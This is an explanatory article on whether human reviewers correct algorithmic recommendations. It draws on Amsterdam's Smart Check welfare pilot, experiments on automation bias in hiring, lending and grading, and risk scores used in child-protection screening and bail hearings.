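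The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 50 men and 61 women, a difference of 22%. A gap of 11 people would occur fairly often even if the model treated both sexes alike. If there were several times as many wrong flags and the same percentage difference, chance would be a poor explanation.

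The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts of the pilot conflict. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If so, the caseworkers' results came from different applicants in an earlier period.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Every further month of testing would have exposed real applicants to the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with so much bias.

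### An investigation is already a harm

Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may not be paid until the investigation ends. People generally apply for welfare because they have run out of money, so an applicant who waits an extra month may fall behind on rent even if the investigator clears her.

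The city eventually grants her the benefit, so statistics on final decisions would show no error, and she has no refusal to appeal. The employee who decides on the benefit can prevent a wrongful refusal but can't give her back the month she lost. Only a review before the investigation could have spared her that loss. In Amsterdam's design, this review was the job of the first of the three employees. The rise in investigations during the pilot suggests that the review did not stop enough wrong flags.

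### How selective checks distort the data

A welfare office learns about errors mainly from the applications it investigates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each submit 100 faulty applications. Caseworkers distrust the first group and send 300 of its applications to investigators, but only 100 from the second group. If the caseworkers choose no better than chance, investigators will find 30 faulty applications in the first group and ten in the second. If the office then records every uninvestigated application as correct, a model trained on those records will rate the first group as three times as risky and flag more of its members. Investigators will then find more of that group's mistakes, which will seem to confirm the model's ratings.

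Smart Check was trained only on investigated cases, which avoids this problem, since 10% of the investigated applications in the example are faulty in both groups. But caseworkers don't choose cases at random. They might flag someone in the first group on a vague suspicion but want strong evidence before flagging someone in the second. Investigators might then find 45 faulty applications among the 300 from the first group (15%) and 40 among the 100 from the second (40%). A model trained on these results would rate the second group as far riskier, even though both groups make the same number of mistakes. Biased selection can therefore make the distrusted group look either worse or better than it is.

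Tests of the model can have the same weakness. Amsterdam counted an application as correctly left alone if the model did not flag it and caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it, so an error that both missed was counted as a success.

Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would help, but it is inefficient when errors are rare. If 3% of unflagged applications are faulty, 300 investigations will find about nine, too few to compare men with women, and about 291 people will have been investigated even though their applications were correct. Checking only the paperwork would be less intrusive, but it would miss errors that show up only in bank statements.

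### The city and the Participation Council

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved Smart Check. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. It reduced the number of variables and removed age in response to the council's objections. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that an algorithm was a disproportionate response.

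De Koning doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Their reasons for distrust went back well before the childcare benefits affair. In 1984 a welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits by a male friend, but she won in court.

Caseworkers already screen every application, so the honest 97% would face scrutiny even without the model, which weakens the argument about proportionality. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association makes the more practical objection that officials could use the software to avoid responsibility, leaving people with errors that are even harder to correct.

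A promise of human review may not persuade people to accept AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their fundamental rejection of it.

The city estimates that Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and some critics would have spent the money differently. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, discussed with a colleague whether the city could have hired more staff for personal contact with residents. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a system would also make mistakes, but the people it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

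The city's best argument is that its caseworkers are biased too. When it ended the pilot, it went back to a process that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that returning to the old process was also a decision and left the existing bias in place. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council's members have always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

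## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a wrong recommendation

Amsterdam trained its welfare staff to resist automation bias, but a welfare office can rarely tell whether such training works, because it often doesn't know which recommendations were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment, where they control what the software recommends, can determine the right answer, and randomly assign who sees which recommendation.

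### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. The experiment involved 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries took two short tests. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and completed 61 sums on average. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. They repaid 108 points on average.

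The researchers used these results to train random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each test, a "generic" model used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic models gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians.

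That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire one or to lend to one. About a third of them decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. Plus and minus signs next to each fact about an applicant showed whether that fact had raised or lowered the overall grade. The signs came from LIME, a post-hoc explanation method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a model's result. The researchers also told people whether their AI used gender and nationality, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

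Participants' choices affected their pay. Bankers received the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid. Human-resources staff received four points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

### Advice that changed few choices

Even when the two applicants were two grades apart, the widest gap in the experiment, the professionals chose the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people did not follow the fair AI more often than the generic one. The table shows how well the chosen applicants performed on average and how well the recommended ones would have done.

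| Applicants | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Seeing the grades didn't improve their results, though always following them would have.

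The grades still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned that preference into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer report are more modest, with the generic AI weakening the preference for women overall and reversing it among male professionals. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, and this shift was larger among the Italian professionals than the German ones.

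A weak influence can have this effect if it always works in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a German and an Italian who are equally good. If the grades tip 5% of these choices towards the German, 50 more Italians miss out on a job, and no single decision looks suspicious.

The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues also found no evidence that it made prejudice more effective, as some researchers have worried a fair AI could. People's own preferences influenced their choices about equally with either AI and without one. The worry was that an employer who dislikes hiring women may misjudge applicants and hire a good woman by accident, but with precise grades he can reject every woman who isn't far better than her rival.

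The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using. This is perhaps the most troubling result for the AI Act, because Article 14 depends heavily on overseers being aware of a system's limits, and a clear warning seems to have done little here. The professionals' own accounts of how much they relied on the AI also had no significant relation to how often they followed it, so asking reviewers whether they defer to the software is unlikely to reveal much.

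### Was it algorithm aversion?

In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals disregarded advice that would have earned them more money. They also overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

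This fits the definition of algorithm aversion, but there are more ordinary explanations. Always following the generic AI would have earned a banker about 43 cents more and someone in human resources about 84 cents more. For the fair AI, the gains were about 33 and 22 cents, respectively. Many people would not study 12 pairs of profiles closely for so little money. Also, no participant received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't separate a dislike of algorithms from a lack of interest in advice generally.

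The professionals were also partly right to ignore the generic AI. Some of its advantage came from gender and nationality, and it would be illegal discrimination for an employer to use them this way. The models may also have looked better than they were, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people the professionals later chose between and had no separate group to test them on.

The experiment's main limitation as a test of human review is that the professionals had no information about the applicants that the generic AI lacked. They could not read a reference or ask about a gap in someone's career. Recruitment experience is also little help in predicting who can add numbers quickly. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said that people were better than AI at judging individual situations, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this.

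### Harsh marks and lenient marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared advice from an AI with the same advice from a person in an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the subject they taught. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist identified each of the five answers as right or wrong.

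Each teacher saw work marked 5, which was either too harsh (the work had four right answers and deserved an 8) or too lenient (it had one right answer and deserved a 2). The researchers told teachers, at random, either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The table shows how far these marks were, on average, from the deserved ones. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off.

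| Mark already given | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the error in the harsh case by 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). In the lenient case the label made no statistically significant difference, though that estimate is imprecise (interval −0.63 to 0.41). They also found in a separate test that the label's effect differed between the two cases.

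The wrong mark itself mattered more than the label saying who gave it. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up nearly half as far off as that mark, even with the checklist in front of them. Whatever the label, the remaining errors were larger when the wrong mark was too lenient. Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI, but the experiment doesn't show that they generally let harsh mistakes stand more than generous ones.

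If reviewers are slower to correct a machine's harsh mistakes than a colleague's, this weakens designs in which only a person may refuse, such as California's rule on medical denials. Those designs are meant to protect people when a machine wrongly recommends refusal. Correcting half of an error also helps a student more than it would help a loan applicant. The student who deserves an 8 gets about 6.5 instead of 5, but a reviewer who moves halfway from refusing a loan towards granting it may still refuse.

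Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers took strictness as a sign of ability: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability only after they had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether or not the mark was harsh, though the difference was smaller when it was.

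The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they don't suggest that an organisation can solve the problem by choosing reviewers who are good with computers. Choosing sceptics may not solve it either. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that most of the teachers did not want to use AI for grading, and that their distrust hadn't made them more vigilant. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, however, sceptics caught more errors in another experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

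### When a person improves on the software

The best overview of research from before the current generation of AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

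People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large difference. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to identify birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

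This is a problem for organisations that want a person to have the final say. They often buy software because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, but staff are least able to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones when it is more accurate than they are.

In a small 2021 experiment, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's results in a maths test, with estimates from a statistical model or from people. Their Oxford Law Blogs post, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, reports that the students' adjustments reduced accuracy. The students were also less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, so reviewers who behave this way would not be a useful safeguard against serious errors.

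Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers and found much the same result. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Only a small share of the studies had tested AI alone, and the agents may have misread some papers. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so the earlier one is still the better guide to credit scores and fraud flags.

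### Explanations, warnings and training

Explaining a recommendation is the most popular remedy for automation bias, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause and effect, since studies with explanations may differ in other ways.

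An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, as well as a right one. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in health care, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. The plus and minus signs in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination either, although they showed people when gender had lowered a woman's grade. Those signs were a post-hoc explanation, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers would do better with an interpretable model.

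Warnings about errors look more promising. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make mistakes, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those warned about mistakes checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. Telling people they were responsible did not increase checking, which is a problem for organisations that expect reviewers to be careful because they have to sign off on the decision.

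Reviewers who check more do not necessarily decide better, and the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no visible effect. The effect of a warning may depend on whether reviewers have enough information to act on it. A reviewer warned that the system makes mistakes can look for them in a full file, but one given only six facts and a grade has nothing to check the grade against.

There is little evidence that general training helps. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites Puppart and Aru's finding that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. Megalokonomou is developing a programme to show teachers when their own judgement is likely to fail. That is a better idea than telling them to be sceptical, but she has not yet reported whether it works.

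### Deciding first, feedback and dividing the work

Having reviewers record a decision before they see the software's advice should reduce anchoring, but there is little evidence that it makes selection decisions more accurate. Kupfer and colleagues cite one study of personnel selection in which the timing of the advice affected how satisfied people were with their decision and how capable they felt, neither of which is a measure of accuracy.

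Deciding before seeing the recommendation also leaves evidence of the recommendation's influence. Laux and Ruschemeier objected to Article 14 on the grounds that deference and honest agreement look the same. If an officer first records "approve" and changes it to "refuse" after seeing a high risk score, a supervisor can see the change and ask for the reason. But officers must then assess every case fully without help, which takes up much of the time the software was meant to save.

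Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases, but the researchers did not test this. Giving useful feedback is also difficult, because a banker would hear about bad loans but not about good borrowers who were refused. Ordinary feedback would therefore teach reviewers to refuse more people. Test cases with known answers, like the fake weapons inserted into airport scans, could correct this bias.

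Organisations can also withhold some of the AI's recommendations, so that reviewers have to judge those cases without help. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a method that reduces automation bias this way, though the benefit depends on withholding the right recommendations.

Finally, the person and the software could do different parts of the job. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, including when compared with whichever of the person or the software did better alone. For a benefit claim, the software could add up the payslips while an officer judges whether the claimant had a good reason for reporting a change late. The officer would then have no overall recommendation to defer to.

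### Why studies find both too much reliance and too little

Researchers mean different things by reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that some measure how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, while others measure how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. A third group looks only at whether the final decisions are better than those people make alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as how well someone tells right advice from wrong, which none of these measures shows.

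Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the reviewer can only accept or reverse each one.

| Result | Reviewer accepts all 100 | Reviewer reverses 10 right and 10 wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Right recommendations reversed | 0 | 10 |

Three studies of these reviewers would reach different conclusions, all correct, depending on what they measured. A study of accuracy would find no difference between the reviewers, a study of missed errors would find that both relied too much on the recommendations, and a study of rejected good advice would find that the second relied on them too little.

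The task also affects how closely people follow a recommendation. The Greek teachers saw a single plausible mark and stayed close to it. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw a column of signs for each applicant and had preferences of their own, so they had more reasons to depart from the recommendation. People may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Such officers would rely too much on advice that matches their prejudices and too little on advice that contradicts them, so neither "over-reliance" nor "under-reliance" alone describes their behaviour well.

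### What a laboratory task leaves out

The Greek teachers graded one exercise, with no other work waiting and no one to criticise them for changing the mark, whereas a reviewer at work may handle thousands of cases with the same software under a manager who monitors their performance figures. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase reliance on the AI or prompt people to think more independently. Studies of working officials, such as child-protection screeners, can help to show which happens.

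Experiments also tend to leave out a person's ability to find out something new, which is the strongest reason for having a person decide. A teacher at the child's school would know whether the child had been ill, and some of the Greek teachers raised this point.

Wrong recommendations are usually far more common in experiments than at work. Every mark the Greek teachers saw was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a simulated test of radiologists in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions (30%) were wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrong recommendations but also reverses 5% of the right ones. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer corrects 150 and wrongly reverses 35, so the number of right decisions rises from 700 to 815. If only 20 are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 10 and wrongly reverses 49, so the number falls from 980 to 941.

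If all 1,000 recommendations were refusals, the reviewer in the second case would correct ten wrongful refusals and wrongly approve 49 people. These overrides are worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is at least about five times as bad as a wrongful approval. That might well be true for a cancer treatment, but probably not for a phone contract.

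## Risk scores shown to child-protection screeners and judges in the United States

Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families the county investigates. For about a year and a half, a software fault made some of the risk scores they saw wrong. This let researchers study whether trained professionals correct wrong scores when children are at stake, which would have been unethical to test by showing wrong scores deliberately.

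Wrongly investigating a family and failing to investigate when a child is in danger are both serious mistakes. An investigation brings officials into the family's home and can end with a child in foster care, so for the parents it is the adverse decision. For a child in danger, the worse outcome is that no one investigates. A rule that only a person may order an investigation would not help that child. Allegheny County has a person decide both when to investigate and when not to.

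### From the phone call to the decision

When a teacher or neighbour calls Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, a screener takes down the details, looks up the family's records, assesses the danger to the child and recommends whether to investigate. After making her recommendation, she runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the family from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads her report with the score and makes the final decision. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched staff do this in July 2021 and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. State law requires the county to investigate reports that a child may have been abused, so the score can affect the decision only on other reports, including many about neglect.

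The first version of the tool combined two models trained on the county's records. One estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county did not. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15. Larger families therefore had more chances of a high score.

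If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons. Estimates of how often supervisors did so range from 21% of these cases, in the study by Cheng and colleagues, to 34%, in the study of the software fault described below.

The county replaced this version in November 2018. The second version no longer uses data on public benefits but does use birth records. It also labels the lowest scores, making "do not investigate" the default unless a supervisor overrides it. The county still uses the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools in 2024, according to the department's evidence review (2024).

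### A fault that displayed wrong scores

The fault affected the first version from its launch in August 2016. Some database queries returned zero even when the records contained relevant information, so the model could score a parent with a long history as if they had none. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and checked which reports the staff had investigated up to December 2017.

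| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Reports wrongly labelled "mandatory" | 57% |

If the staff had followed the score, the first two percentages would be about the same. They were especially good at noticing when a high-risk family had a low score. Among families whose correct score made an investigation "mandatory", the staff investigated about the same share regardless of the score displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Among the families they visited in the 11–15 range, investigators also opened a case for more than half of those whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

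The staff had taken the tool into account. After its launch, they still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the share they investigated among reports whose correct score was in the "mandatory" range rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top of the scale, overestimated scores made no clear difference to their decisions. A family wrongly labelled "mandatory" was still more likely than not to be investigated. This may be partly because declining such a report required extra paperwork and a supervisor's approval.

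An important limit of the study is that the "correct" score is only what the tool would have calculated from the right data, and that staff could see much of that data on another screen. A screener who had just read about five earlier reports would have good reason to doubt a score of 4. If the model itself gave too much weight to those reports, the score would be consistent with the records, and the error would be much harder to notice.

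### Racial gaps with and without the staff's discretion

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, selecting every family with a score of 15 or more. They first found that this would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than the staff's decisions did. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table uses the corrected figures, and the last row follows from their counts of children in the "mandatory" range.

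| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The comparison with a cut-off of 15 puts the tool at a slight disadvantage, because that cut-off would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while the staff investigated about 47%. But the tool's gap is still wider than the staff's when only the "mandatory" cases, about 27% of the total, are investigated, so the staff's discretion narrowed the gap.

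The first two rows are less encouraging for the tool because the gap was almost the same before it launched. However, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) finds that the tool reduced racial gaps. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, which doesn't make their result wrong but is a reason to want an independent replication.

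The staff narrowed the tool's racial gap mostly without trying to. Several told Cheng and colleagues that the tool overestimated risk for families with a long history of using public services and underestimated it for families who could pay for private ones. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to decline the report because the child was already in the state's care. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting scores like this one reduces the racial gap even if nobody considers race. Five screeners said they also considered racial bias in who gets reported.

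An equal rate of investigation may not be the right goal, because two groups of children may differ in how much danger they face. To judge whether the staff were right to depart from the score, researchers need to know which children were in danger. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 51.0% accurate and the staff 46.5%, but with the corrected data the tool was 48.4% accurate and the staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that neither can safely be called more accurate than the other.

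### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

These decisions are hard to evaluate partly because they affect the outcomes researchers would use to judge them. If a family's risk score favored an investigation but staff decided against one, and the child never entered foster care, the child may have been safe or may have stayed in a dangerous home because nobody came. Similarly, if a judge requires bail that a defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

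Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring an outcome they can observe whatever the screener decides, such as hospital treatment for injuries. A badly injured child will probably go to hospital whether or not the county has investigated the family. However, hospital records leave out untreated injuries and include ordinary accidents.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to test a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores either shown to staff or hidden. A child kept that assignment if someone reported the family again.

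The county decides in teams of about five. Someone reads the new allegation aloud, and then a supervisor usually looks up the score. The team discusses the case until everyone agrees. The model scores the family's history but has no access to the new allegation. A score of 20 means a 48% chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, while a score of 15 means a 14% chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score out of 20, which makes families scoring 15 and 20 look more alike than they are.

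Children in the group with visible scores had about 13 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children, compared with 17 in the other group, a reduction of 21%. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). About 0.6% of children had extremely high values on this index, compared with 1.5% in the other group. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index or the cut-off for extreme values, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

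The teams seem to have achieved these gains by choosing better among families with similar scores. The gains did not come from following the score, since the teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without it and did not investigate more high-scoring families when they could see it. When they could see the score, their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, and the benefits were concentrated in cases where they noted uncertainty. Perhaps the score, by summarizing the family's past, left the teams more time to think about the present. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well.

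They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the model, it did no better than the teams who could see the score, though the difference was not statistically significant. Relying on the model alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, this gap nearly disappeared. The result is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have been as small as 23.

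A second trial, in Northampton County, supports the idea that scores can help, though they seem to have worked differently there. Supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals. According to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, the score led to more foster-care placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

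### A points score at the bail hearing

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives the judge a points-based score that uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of a missed court date and a new crime on separate six-level scales, and has a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy, such as how much risk the county tolerates, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

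In a randomised trial, the judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which describes it as the first randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation.

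| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in about 75% of cases instead of 70%. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases whether or not the judge saw the PSA, which recommended it in more than a third.

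### How to compare decisions when outcomes are missing

Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two errors. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. They can directly count only the false negatives, because nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved without it.

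Random assignment solves most of this problem. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge gives 750 people a signature bond, of whom 600 return to court and 150 do not. With the score, the judge gives 740 people a signature bond, of whom 610 return and 130 do not. The score therefore results in 20 fewer false negatives and ten fewer false positives. The false positives fall because random assignment makes the groups similar, so each should contain about the same number of people who would return, and the judge with the score gave ten more of them a signature bond. The researchers still don't know the total number of false positives in either group, but they know the difference, which is what they need to evaluate the score.

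The comparison works only if the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants about a high score and this frightened some of them into coming back to court, the comparison would be misleading.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers had to calculate a range of possible results for it. The comparison with the judge depends on the cases in which the two disagreed. Without seeing the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom it would have recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see how they behaved. If 160 of them behaved well, for example, the PSA would have produced 160 false positives that the judge avoided. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail where the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature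 bond. At most, all 89 were false positives that the PSA would have avoided, so in this example the PSA alone would have produced at least 71 more false positives than the judge.

### The judge, the score and both together

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the number of false positives, false negatives or total errors, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

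The PSA alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It produced substantially more false positives, and significantly more total errors for missed court dates and violent crimes. Any reduction in false negatives was therefore too small to make up for the unnecessary bail. In the same study, a large language model also did worse than the judge, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

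This is evidence against letting the PSA's formula set bail, but weaker evidence that the judge is better at telling risky people from safe ones. Only about 5% of people in the study committed a new violent crime. If an unnecessary bail order and a missed violent crime count as equally bad errors, requiring bail from almost anyone is likely to be an error, so a system that requires it more often will look worse. The formula might do much better if it recommended bail only at higher scores. The ranking might also change if one violent crime counted as worse than ten unnecessary bail orders.

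Grimon and Mills point out that Imai and colleagues evaluated only one judge, so another judge might have used the score better or worse. But the disappointing result is typical. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice in *Man and Machine* and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

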